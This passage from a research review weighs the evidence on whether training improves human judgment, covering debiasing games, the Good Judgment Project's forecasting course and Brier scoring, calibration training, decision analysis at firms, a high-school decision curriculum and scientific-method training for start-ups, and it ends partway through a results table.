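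Even 0.26 may be too high, because Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result, and found some sign that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. They conclude that lessons can reduce bias on the tasks they target, but that researchers still need to establish whether they change real decisions. Korteling and colleagues had reached much the same view four years earlier. They would like follow-ups of at least a year, but none of the 12 studies they reviewed followed participants for more than 12 weeks.

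Some kinds of training seem to work better than others. The University of Queensland (2025), where some of the team work, reports that students gained most from training that covered a range of biases, and that feedback on their own judgments could help them become more accurate. Two of the researchers write in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that games did better than lectures. But games do not always do better. *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation through a Digital Game* (Lee, Dunbar and colleagues, 2016) compared a game with a slideshow. Each had some effect on its own, but the effect faded within four weeks, and only students who received both kept their gains.

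Longer training may matter more than a better medium. Bishop, Feltz and Conway's *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (2026) followed 397 students in philosophy classes at an American state university, some of whom took a semester-long course in critical thinking. The teachers began with cases so easy that nearly everyone accepted the rule, such as ignoring effort already spent on a failing relationship. They then mixed in harder cases for the rest of the semester without saying which rule applied, and when students made mistakes, reminded them of the rule they had already accepted. The course reduced four biases, including the sunk cost fallacy and the neglect of opportunity costs, by more than 0.80, and the effects still appeared on new questions 16 months later. It had no such effect on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck due.

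The method is promising because it trains people to notice when a rule applies, which Kahneman and Tversky's squash players failed to do. But the students had chosen their own classes, and the researchers measured the results with written surveys, so this evidence reaches level 2. The five errors the course targeted did not include confirmation bias.

### Does training reduce confirmation bias?

The two members of the meta-analysis team write that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge through education". Students could understand the idea and still look for information that supported what they already believed. The abstract of the meta-analysis is more cautious. It lists confirmation bias as a common target of training, but its example of a bias that seems hard to overcome is representativeness. This is puzzling because representativeness was the bias that Morewedge and colleagues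 reduced most.

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, report the opposite for confirmation bias. They trained experts who had just finished assessing the risks of floods, terrorism and other disasters for a European government, along with master's students in related subjects. After a 15-minute lecture on biases and a break, each group worked through the racing case together. Before and after the training, everyone answered versions of the card puzzle and the cake problem, some rewritten to be about national risks. Both the experts and the students gave fewer biased answers the second time. The experts were less biased than the students from the start, even on questions unrelated to their work.

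The 2025 study therefore used the racing case as part of the lesson and the puzzles as the test, the reverse of the Paris study. People improved in both directions, which is encouraging. But the 2025 study gave its first and second tests in the same session and had no untrained group, so practice could account for some or all of the gain. Considerable bias also remained, with experts averaging at least 35% biased answers on every set of questions and students at least 45%.

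| Study | Participants | Comparison | Test of confirmation bias | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morewedge and colleagues | 243 people in Pittsburgh | Before and after; game or video | Written questions in six formats | None; 8 weeks | Game 1.09, then 0.58; video 0.38, then 0.26 |
| Sellier and colleagues | 290 business students | Trained before or after the case | One decision in a class case | Up to 52 days | 58.8% of trained and 72.2% of untrained chose wrongly |
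| Heerma van Voss and colleagues | 56 experts, 116 students | Before and after | Card and cause-finding puzzles | Same session | Less bias in both groups |
| Swaryandini and colleagues | Students in 54 trials | Trained and control groups | Varied between trials | Varied | 0.26 for all biases together; two of the team saw little change in confirmation bias |

The studies with good results could hardly have changed the average in the meta-analysis, because it covered only randomised trials. Sellier and colleagues assigned students by timetable, and Heerma van Voss and colleagues had no control group and published after the meta-analysis.

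The kind of training probably explains part of the conflict. Korteling and colleagues describe three experiments by other teams in which a game reduced confirmation bias but a training video had no measurable effect. In one, the video's viewers became slightly more biased, though not significantly. Dunbar and colleagues (2017) found that another such game worked better when people played it longer and repeatedly. If most classroom lessons resemble the video more than the game, a review of classroom lessons will find little effect. However, the first version of *Missing* was a game with feedback and it also failed, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation.

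A difference between the measures may matter more. The games mostly teach a rule about searching for evidence and test it with questions about cards, cakes and strangers, but confirmation bias also covers how people interpret and remember evidence. Korteling and colleagues suspect that players learn a "trick" of this sort without changing the wider tendency. Few people have any stake in whether honey improved a cake, whereas an analyst who has warned a minister of an attack has a reputation to protect and will see the contrary evidence one ambiguous report at a time.

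The racing case comes closer to this, because the rewards give students a reason to hope that racing is safe. But the students first saw the question that day and had never defended an answer to it. The positive studies therefore support only the claim that practice with feedback can teach people to test an idea they are not attached to, at least for some weeks. None of them measured whether training helps people give up a belief they have held for years or argued for in public.

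## Probability training for geopolitical forecasters

The tests of *Missing* used puzzles and an invented business case, and their designers decided in advance which answers were right. IARPA also funded a test that scored answers against real events. From 2011 to 2015, five university-based teams competed in its forecasting tournament to give the most accurate probabilities for questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to a short course in reasoning about the future or to no course, then compared the accuracy of their tournament forecasts over the following eight to ten months.

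### How to score a forecast

The tournament used the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. On a question with two possible outcomes, it is

Brier score = (f_yes − o_yes)² + (f_no − o_no)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome, and o is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. (Some researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score.)

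Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who says an event is 90% likely. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.5 either way.

A forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, and the score for a question is the average of the daily scores while a forecast stood. Suppose someone forecasts 60% for six days and 90% for the next four, and the event happens. The daily score is 0.32 at 60% and 0.02 at 90%, so the score for the question is (6 × 0.32 + 4 × 0.02) ÷ 10 = 0.20.

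Forecasters do best under this rule by stating the probability they believe. Lower scores are better, and a person who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 from saying 70%, 0.50 from saying 90%, and 0.60 from saying 100%.

The Good Judgment Project's course improved scores by about 10%, for example from 0.40 to 0.36. A forecaster who always gave about 55% to the outcome that later happened would score 0.40, and one who always gave it about 58% would score 0.36. That difference in probability sounds much less impressive than 10%. But anyone can score 0.50 on two-outcome questions by always saying 50%, and the same gain increases a forecaster's advantage over that score from 0.10 to 0.14.

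The Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so her forecasts can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

### What the course taught

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the course changed over four years. It never took more than an hour. In the first year it had two versions. Probability training covered base rates, historical trends, averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases. Scenario training asked people to question their assumptions, identify what drives events, imagine the best and worst cases, and make sure their probabilities added up to 100%. The project merged the two in the second year, and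 in the third it added lessons on politics and taught everything under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The examples below apply its ten principles to a question from the first year, whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

| Principle | What a forecaster might do |
|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Count how often Italian prime ministers lost office in past periods of the same length |
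| Hunt for the right information | Find out how large the government's majority is |
| Adjust and update forecasts | Raise the probability after the government loses a vote, by as much as the news warrants |
| Mathematical and statistical models | Look for a model of how long coalition governments survive |
| Post-mortem analysis | Once the answer is known, work out what went wrong or right |
| Select the right questions | Skip the question if other people know far more about Italy |
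| Know the power players | Ask what the coalition partners want |
| Norms and protocols of institutions | Check how a confidence vote works |
| Other perspectives | Read what the opposition expects |
| Wildcards | Leave some probability for an illness or a scandal |

A comparison class, or reference class, is a set of similar past cases in which the frequency of an outcome gives a starting estimate. Chang and colleagues illustrate it with the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, about 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons and about 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the Middle East, the latter figure was 3 of 18, or 17%. Analysts could have started from 17% and adjusted for what they knew about Iraq, but they apparently never considered a base rate. By Bayes's rule, moving from 17% to 95% takes evidence that is 95 times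 as likely if the weapons exist as if they don't.

The principle doesn't specify which reference class to use, so forecasters still need judgment to choose one. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and a class of countries with that history would give a much higher starting probability. Two people who both follow the principle can therefore start with very different estimates.

A sound method can also do worse on a single question, so only an average over many questions can show who forecasts better. One tournament question in September 2011 was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the historical rate for four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard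 officer to death, which counted as a yes. Trained teams averaged 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%.

### Four years of results

Each year's tournament had between 100 and 150 questions, and volunteers chose which ones to answer. The volunteers were well educated, and about five in six were men. The project paid them up to $250 a year for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, but they could see their scores and ranking. Chang and colleagues compared trained and untrained people who worked alone.

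| Year | Course | Untrained: people and score | Trained: people and score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability | 152; 0.42 | 119; 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario | 152; 0.42 | 113; 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Combined | 194; 0.39 | 205; 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | CHAMPS KNOW | 116; 0.34 | 97; 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | CHAMPS KNOW | 131; 0.38 | 102; 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, although year 2 reached 12%. More confusingly, the text gives average adjusted scores in year 4 of −0.01 for 131 trained people and −0.08 for 102 untrained people. Lower scores are better, so this would mean that training made forecasts worse. The paper's table reverses these labels, which fits the 7% improvement reported in the text. The table must be right, because the paper also counts 119 untrained newcomers in year 4, more than the 102 untrained people given in the text.

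Adjusted for question difficulty, the gaps are about d = 0.5 in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 0.3 in each of the last two. That is at least as good as the average debiasing lesson, and the improvement lasted for months on questions that weren't written for the course. The additional lessons on politics didn't produce a larger gain, though the questions and the people also changed between years.

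Chang and colleagues analysed only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year, which may have biased the comparison. They explain that people below this threshold received no payment or invitation to return, and probably hadn't taken the task seriously. But trained people answered fewer questions in the first year, so the filter may have removed more of them. If the three groups compared here started at about that year's average of 177 members, the filter removed roughly one in seven of the untrained and a third of the trained. The remaining trained people may have been unusually keen, which could make the training look more effective than it was.

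But the filter probably doesn't explain the result. Mellers and colleagues seem to have included nearly all of the 1,593 people who gave forecasts outside the project's prediction markets in year 1, and they also found that training improved accuracy. The largest gain came in year 2, when few people can have dropped out of the analysis because each group started with slightly more than 200.

Many people in the later years were returning volunteers, who stayed in their old groups and had already shown they were willing to persist, so newcomers provide a cleaner comparison. Trained newcomers did better than untrained ones by 10%, 3% and 7% in years 2, 3 and 4. None of these differences is statistically reliable alone (p = 0.07, 0.30 and 0.06), but together they are unlikely to be due to chance (combined p of about 0.006).

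It is less clear which part of the course helped. Among people working alone, scenario training did as well as probability training. If the rules of probability were the important part, scenario training should have done worse, since it resembled the training that intelligence agencies already gave their analysts. In a larger sample that also included people who worked in teams or could see other people's forecasts, Mellers and colleagues found a small advantage for probability training. Both versions of the course warned people about biases, which may account for some of the benefit.

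The best evidence for a particular principle comes from year 4, when trained people could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts that cited comparison classes were more accurate than others. The political principles, taken together, had no such link with accuracy. Forecasts that cited post-mortems were much less accurate, probably because people conduct a post-mortem after a mistake. These links therefore can't establish that using a principle changes accuracy. For example, people may use a comparison class when they already understand a question well. The analysis also treated every explanation as independent, although the same people wrote many of them.

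Trained forecasters ticked the box for comparison classes on only 580 of about 6,700 explanations, or 9%. They ticked "hunt for the right information" five times as often. Some may have used a base rate without recording it, but even motivated volunteers seem to seldom apply the most promising rule they have learned. If so, the course could be improved, perhaps by having people practise finding a comparison class until they do it unprompted.

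Putting people in teams improved their forecasts more than training did. In the middle weeks of year 1's longer questions, untrained people scored 0.40 alone and 0.33 in teams, while trained people working alone scored 0.36 (lower is better). In year 2, training helped people who worked alone more than it helped people in teams. An organisation whose analysts already discuss their forecasts should therefore expect less from a course than Chang and colleagues' figures suggest.

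The tournament's evidence reaches level 1, and the test was unusually demanding for that level because the events were real and the effects lasted for months. But forecasting was exactly what the course taught, and everyone knew that the project was measuring their accuracy.

### Which questions people chose, and when they answered

Forecasters in the tournament could improve their scores without forecasting any better, by picking easy questions or waiting until the answer was nearly known. Timing made a clear difference to the scores of people who worked alone in year 1 on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

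| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

An untrained person's forecasts improved by 0.13 between the first week and the last, which was about three times the benefit of probability training in the first week. People who answered a little later than others could therefore appear more skilled.

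Mellers and colleagues tried to address both problems. They compared each forecast with other forecasts on the same question, so that nobody gained by choosing easy ones. Training still predicted accuracy after they also controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of updates. The table supports this finding, because trained people did better within each period.

In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the same two years of data using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability from their pattern of answers. Once they accounted for factors such as which questions people chose and when they answered, the effects of training and teamwork shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed.

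Mellers replied in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that choosing questions and timing answers are skills accurate forecasters need. A statistical argument supports her view. If randomly assigned groups choose different questions, the course probably caused the difference, and controlling for question choice removes part of the course's effect from the estimate. From the third year, the course told people to select the right questions, but Hauenstein and colleagues studied only the first two years.

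Which analysis is more useful depends on who is using it. Mellers's broader notion of skill makes sense for an investor, who can ignore companies she doesn't understand and wait for more news. An intelligence analyst has to answer a minister's question by the date the minister needs it, so a course that mainly taught people to be selective would do little to help him.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, took another approach and changed the score. The ordinary Brier score ignores the days before a person's first forecast. Their time-weighted version counts those days as if the person had given every outcome the same probability, and gives later days more weight because forecasting usually gets easier:

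time-weighted score = Σ(w_t × e_t) ÷ Σw_t

Here e_t is the Brier score on day t, and w_t is the weight of that day. If the person hasn't yet answered a two-outcome question, e_t is 0.5. In the simplest version, w_t = t.

Suppose a question is open for ten days and the event happens. Anna says 70% throughout, while Ben waits until day 9 and then says 90%. The ordinary score is 0.18 for Anna and 0.02 for Ben, so Ben looks much better. The time-weighted score is still 0.18 for Anna but about 0.33 for Ben, because he gave no forecast for most of the period.

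Schuler and colleagues applied several scores to all four years of the tournament, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Training had a small association with better ordinary Brier scores but no significant association with any score that accounted for timing. When they penalized missing days but weighted all days equally, forecasters ranked in nearly the same order as when late errors also counted more. The penalty for missing days therefore seems to matter much more than the extra weight on late errors.

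Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and teamwork delay forecasts by taking up time. But an hour's course can't have delayed anyone much on questions that stayed open for 112 days on average. Trained people may instead have done more research before forecasting, though they did not test this. The null result is also weaker than it sounds, because they examined 29 variables for each score and so used very strict 99.92% confidence intervals, which could easily hide a small benefit.

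Karimi Motahhar and Gruca (2025) analysed only people's first forecasts on each question in *How does training improve individual forecasts?*, which excludes any benefit from frequent updating. They modelled 39,481 of these forecasts from 851 people over two years and distinguished two kinds of bias. A compensatory bias goes in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale, as when events that a forecaster calls 90% likely happen 75% of the time and events she calls 10% likely happen 25% of the time. A non-compensatory bias goes in the same direction across the scale, as when someone overestimates the chance of every kind of change. Training reduced the compensatory bias in both years, but the non-compensatory bias only in the second. This suggests that training improved how people used the probability scale, although the timing of first forecasts could still vary.

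Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with Hauenstein and colleagues to settle the dispute. Everyone would forecast the same questions in the same period, and the researchers would vary only training and teamwork. The Mack Institute, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, lists it as a funded proposal and gives no results. For now, there is good evidence that the course raised tournament scores, but weaker evidence that it would help someone who can't choose which question to answer or when to answer it.

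### Teaching people how sure to be

Calibration training has a narrower aim than the Good Judgment Project's course. People answer questions, say how confident they are, and learn how often they were right at each level of confidence. Since the method doesn't depend on politics, a company could in principle use it for any staff who estimate probabilities.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested this training on 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Using the more challenging version of the app for less than half an hour modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The result would count as level 2 because the training was not about football. But it depends on statistically matching similar students, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues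 call it only a proof of concept.

In two larger experiments, simple feedback did not help people even on the task they had practised (level 1). Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, asked 610 people in one experiment and 871 in another which of two cities had the larger population. Some learned after each question whether they were right. Others also received a score that reflected their confidence, and after each block of questions learned whether they had been over- or underconfident. Neither group became better calibrated. Open-minded people were better calibrated overall but didn't improve more than others.

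In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) studied seventy Canadian intelligence analysts who took a commercial online course of three to four hours, with repeated tests and feedback. The course taught them to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, and to compare their estimates with a bet. An analyst who says she is 90% sure that a city's population lies between two numbers should find a bet on that range as attractive as a lottery with a 90% chance of winning. If she prefers the lottery, her range is too narrow.

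Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities. They also judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger, giving a confidence between 50% and 100% for each. Their ranges were too narrow before training, a form of overconfidence, and better calibrated afterward. But on the true-or-false statements, they were underconfident before training and became more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other.

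After the course, the analysts lowered their confidence on both tasks. If they had learned to judge their own accuracy, they would have lowered it on the first and raised it on the second. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made them less confident without making them better at monitoring their own judgment. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein had suspected the same of earlier training, and the racing case in Paris did not rule it out. The study had no untrained group, so practice might explain some of the change, but it is hard to see why practice alone would make people more underconfident.

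Training that lowers analysts' confidence could make their forecasts at work less useful, even if it improves their scores when they estimate ranges for general-knowledge questions. Kelly and Mandel cite a study of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts in which analysts were already underconfident, perhaps because a cautious estimate attracts less blame. An analyst who says 60% when the evidence supports 85% gives a minister less to act on.

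The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were overconfident, so becoming more cautious would have helped them. But caution can't fully explain their gains, because training also improved their resolution, which is how well their forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones. Moving every forecast closer to 50% doesn't improve resolution. Later or better-chosen forecasts could, however, so the improvement doesn't settle the dispute with Hauenstein and colleagues.

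### From a better forecast to a better decision

A more accurate probability changes a decision only if it crosses the point where another option becomes better. Suppose a company will lose $100,000 if a government imposes sanctions, and can insure against the loss for $30,000. Insurance is worth buying if the probability of sanctions is above 30%. A forecaster whose estimate improves from 55% to 58% gives the company better information, but the company buys the policy either way. The improvement would matter only if the policy cost between $55,000 and $58,000.

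Over many decisions, the gains can still add up to an excellent return on an hour of training. Suppose the company faces a long series of such choices, with prices spread evenly between nothing and the full loss. If the event happens, a company that followed a forecast of p has wrongly refused every policy priced above a fraction p of the loss. Averaged over all prices, these mistakes cost (1 − p)² ÷ 2 of the loss, which is a quarter of the Brier score, 2(1 − p)². The same relation holds if the event doesn't happen. Lowering the average Brier score from 0.40 to 0.36 would therefore reduce the average cost of mistakes from 10% of the amount at risk to 9%, or from $10,000 to $9,000 per decision.

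The calculation assumes that someone acts on the forecast, but the tournament had no minister or manager who did. Mellers and colleagues begin their paper with a scene from *Zero Dark Thirty* in which the director of the CIA asks for a yes or no on whether Osama bin Laden is in a certain house, and the deputy replies that the probability is 60%. A director who treats every probability above 50% as a yes will make the same decision at 55% as at 58%.

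Accurate forecasts can also come too late to improve decisions. Schuler and colleagues give the most weight to accuracy near the end of a question, when errors are least excusable, but a government may have to act months earlier. They also note that managers often reverse their decisions in response to later, less accurate forecasts. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, by fp21, a group that wants American foreign policy to make more use of evidence, cites research showing that policymakers often ignore predictions.

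## Decision-analysis courses and founders taught to test their ideas

To act on a forecast of 60%, a manager needs to know what each option would bring if the event happens and if it doesn't. In decision analysis, an analyst works this out by listing the options, the possible outcomes of each, and the probability and value of every outcome, and then compares the options. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, describe the aim as using normative models to help people decide better, while allowing for the limits of human judgment. An analyst who models a research project, for example, will leave out some uncertainties and competitors' reactions that a perfectly rational firm would consider, because a simpler model is easier to build and solve.

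### What it is worth to know in advance

Suppose a company can launch a product or drop it. The launch has a 40% chance of gaining 100 and a 60% chance of losing 50 (in thousands of dollars), so its expected value is

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−50) = 10

Dropping the product earns nothing. A company that can afford the loss should therefore launch, even though it will probably lose money. The two options are equally good when the chance of success is one in three, because a loss of 50 is then twice as likely as a gain of 100. The company should launch if the chance is above this decision threshold and drop the product if it is below.

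If the company could learn the result in advance, it would launch only if the product would succeed. It would gain 100 in 40% of cases and lose nothing in the rest, for an expected value of 40. Perfect information would raise the expected value from 10 to 40, so it is worth up to 30.

Real tests are less reliable. Suppose a pilot in one city is right 80% of the time, whether the product is good or bad. By Bayes's rule, a good result raises the chance of success from 40% to 73%, and a bad result lowers it to 14%, which is below the threshold. A company that launches only after a good result can expect 26, so the pilot is worth up to 16. A pilot that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a bad result the chance of success would be about 35% and the company would still launch. As with the insurance against sanctions, better information is worth paying for only if it could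 change the decision.

The calculation also compares only the options already listed. If another firm would pay 25 for the design, selling it beats launching, but estimating the 40% more carefully would not have revealed that. Many courses therefore spend much of their time on finding options and working out what the decision-maker wants.

This arithmetic doesn't show that people who learn the method end up better off. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, raised that question in a chapter of Kugler, Smith and colleagues' *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments* (2008). He calls a method "weakly effective" if it leads people to choices they demonstrably prefer before they experience the results, and "strongly effective" if it helps them achieve their goals over the long run. Only level 4 evidence could show that a method is strongly effective.

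### Graduates' opinions of their own decisions

Siebert, Kunz and Rolf evaluated three decision-making courses in a 2021 study, which Rolf (2022) reprinted in *Essays on Proactive Decision-Making*. They use the term "proactive decision making" for a combination of four skills and two personality traits. The skills are identifying one's objectives, searching for information, finding alternatives, and thinking ahead about which decisions to make and when. The traits are taking the initiative and striving for improvement.

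One course was a five-week online programme taken mostly by professionals. The others were for students at a German technical university and an Austrian business school. Before and shortly after the course, everyone rated their own skills from 1 to 7 and their satisfaction with their decisions from 0 to 10. The comparison group was made up of 92 business students who took no such course and 86 people who answered the questions twice while waiting for the Austrian course to start.

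| Group | People | Workload | Skills, before and after | Satisfaction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online course | 578 | Under 30 hours | 5.25; 5.40 | 6.68; 6.97 |
| German course | 106 | 150 hours | 5.13; 5.40 | 6.80; 7.12 |
| Austrian course | 237 | 150 hours | 5.23; 5.47 | 6.91; 7.22 |
| No course, or still waiting | 178 | None | 5.33; 5.30 | 6.89; 6.94 |

Across the three courses combined, skills improved by about d = 0.25 and satisfaction by about 0.22. Personality traits stayed the same, as the researchers had predicted. The comparison group's ratings hardly moved, so answering the questions twice doesn't explain the gains. However, people were not randomly assigned to the groups, and the analysis left out anyone who didn't complete both questionnaires.

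Both outcomes in the table are self-reports. UBC Sauder's *Proactive Decision Making (PDM)* lists "I excel at identifying opportunities" as one of the statements people rate. Someone who has just spent weeks studying how to generate alternatives has good reason to agree more strongly, whether or not they generate more. The researchers could have set people a problem and counted the alternatives they produced. Rolf cites experiments that did measure this and found that people produced more and better options when reminded of their objectives.

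The study's one outside check came from teammates on the Austrian course, who rated the skills of 114 participants. Their average rating was 5.57, almost the same as the participants' own 5.54. The two sets of ratings were moderately correlated (r = 0.46), so the participants were probably not just boasting. But the teammates gave their ratings only after the course, so these can't show whether anyone had improved. A year later, 77 of the 237 Austrian participants answered the questions again, and their self-ratings had not fallen, but they may well have been the people who found the course most useful.

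The researchers didn't ask anyone in this study to solve a problem or make a decision, so its evidence doesn't clearly reach even level 1. It does suggest that graduates feel more capable and more satisfied.

The same three researchers go further in the published highlights of a separate paper, *Effects of proactive decision making on life satisfaction* (Siebert, Kunz and Rolf, 2020), where they state that proactive decision making "increases" satisfaction with life. Their data came from a survey that measured everything at one time. Content people may rate themselves highly on any flattering question, and people with money and good health have more options to be proactive about. The survey can't distinguish these explanations from a causal effect. Even if the link were causal, a course that raises self-rated skill by a fifth of a point would not necessarily make anyone happier.

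### Decisions in a history class

In *Teaching Decision Making to Adolescents*, Beyth-Marom, Fischhoff and colleagues list ten decision-making curricula for young people, including one for sex education, and describe them as a small subset of those on sale. Such programmes range from kindergarten to college level. According to Rolf, most of the evaluations that Beyth-Marom and colleagues reviewed reported success, but judged it by students' reactions or how much students had learned.

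Jacobson, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Improved Learning in U.S. History and Decision Competence with Decision-Focused Curriculum*, ran a more demanding test at a large high school in Oregon. They randomly assigned all 402 tenth-graders to ordinary history classes or to history classes that included about 15 hours of decision training. Students who received the training analysed historical figures' goals, options, uncertainties and trade-offs. When they studied industrialisation, for example, they played steelworkers deciding whether to strike for higher pay.

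Both groups took the same two tests at the start and end of the course. One had 42 history questions. The other measured decision-making competence through tasks on sunk costs, overconfidence, the effects of wording and similar topics. The course had not drilled these tasks, so success on them would count as level 2.

| Test | Decision classes, start and end | Ordinary classes, start and end | Difference in gains |
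|---|---|---|---|
| History (out of 42) | 18.19; 25.97 | 17.41; 23.78 | 1.41 |
| Decision competence | 0.01; 0.14 | −0.09; −0.01 | 0.05 |

Jacobson and colleagues describe the effect on history scores as 5.2%, or half a grade. That figure compares final scores, but the decision classes were already slightly ahead at the start. Comparing gains reduces it to 3.4%. For decision competence, two-thirds of the final gap existed before the first lesson, and the difference in gains is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the researchers' own statistical test, decision skills improved significantly more in the decision classes (p = 0.015). But a difference between the groups in how closely students' second scores followed their first could also produce a significant result, so the test alone doesn't establish a larger average gain.

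A more serious problem is that only 278 of the 402 students completed all the tests, 100 from the decision classes and 178 from the ordinary classes. The four decision classes had at most 30 students each, so at most 20 of their students did not complete all the tests. In the ordinary classes, at least 104 did not, which is more than a third of the students there. Losses this uneven could have made the two groups no longer comparable, despite the random assignment.

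The teachers were not randomly assigned either. The researchers chose the two who taught the decision classes partly because they were willing to change how they taught. These two also received a week of training, which the other three teachers did not. Jacobson and colleagues argue that better teachers would have raised both scores together, whereas the gain on each test remained after they adjusted for the other. But a lively teacher could still have helped with both subjects without helping the same students in each. The researchers called for a larger trial with more schools and a long-term follow-up. Their results justify one, but don't yet show that students make better choices about college, work or health.

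### A billion dollars at Kodak

Companies have stronger reasons than schools to find out whether decision analysis pays. Clemen and Kwit (2001), in *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, used company records to estimate that decision analysis had contributed about a billion dollars over the decade. *Management and Application of Decision and Risk Analysis in Du Pont* credits the method with a strategy that added $175 million to the value of one of Du Pont's businesses.

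Figures like these depend on a comparison with what the company would have done without the analysis. Company records can't contain the results of a plan that nobody carried out, so someone has to estimate them. Clemen and Kwit point out that companies find it hard to document the value of decision analysis because a typical project happens only once.

Value added may also be a forecast rather than a result. Teams at Du Pont used the method to choose strategies with the greatest expected value for shareholders. In the earlier example, an analyst who persuades the company to sell its design for 25 instead of launching could claim to have added 15. But if the true chance of success was 60%, the launch was actually worth 40, and the advice cost the company 15.

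Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes such claims too high on average, even when each estimate is unbiased. If ten strategies are all worth nothing and the analysts' estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking strategy will appear to be worth about 15. Adding up the estimated values of all the chosen strategies adds up these errors too.

The Kodak estimate may still be roughly right, because overlooking one option can cost a large company tens of millions of dollars. Kodak's bankruptcy in 2012 doesn't disprove the estimate, since the company might have failed sooner without the analyses. In 2008, Clemen himself was still asking whether the method gets people what they want over the long run.

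### Start-ups taught to think like scientists

Start-ups are convenient for answering that question with a randomised trial because a founder may have to decide several times within a year or so whether to continue, change the plan or give up. Researchers can also observe whether the firm earns money.

*A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which a team in Milan gave 116 Italian start-ups ten training sessions in 2016 and followed them for about a year. Half the founders learned what the researchers call a scientific approach, which resembles decision analysis with more emphasis on gathering evidence. A founder states a theory of why customers will want the product, derives hypotheses that could turn out false, tests them, and revises the plan based on the results.

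Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, added three more trials and analysed all 759 firms together. They give the example of a London entrepreneur who sold consumer electronics. He theorised that most customers don't understand technology and only want to solve a specific problem. He inferred that he should advertise solutions rather than products, and tested this by presenting some memory cards as the right ones for particular devices. Those cards sold much better than the rest, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

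The comparison group also received a full course, with the same number of sessions, and every instructor taught both groups. All the founders learned to describe a business on one page with a standard template and to run interviews, surveys and experiments. Founders in the comparison group could use these tools however they liked, while the others had to use them to state and test a theory. In both groups, instructors advised a larger sample if a founder planned to survey too few customers.

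Research assistants telephoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. The table shows the estimated effect of the scientific training, with p-values in brackets. A radical change is a major change in what the firm offers or which customers it serves.

| Trial | Firms | Closing (percentage points) | Number of radical changes | Revenue (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
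| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 (0.65) | +0.26 (0.02) | +10,799 (0.13) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 (0.04) | +0.01 (0.86) | +1,517 (0.14) |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 (0.08) | −0.47 (0.19) | +3,254 (0.03) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 (0.04) | −0.04 (0.59) | +12,228 (0.16) |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 (0.001) | −0.05 (0.49) | +6,999 (0.03) |

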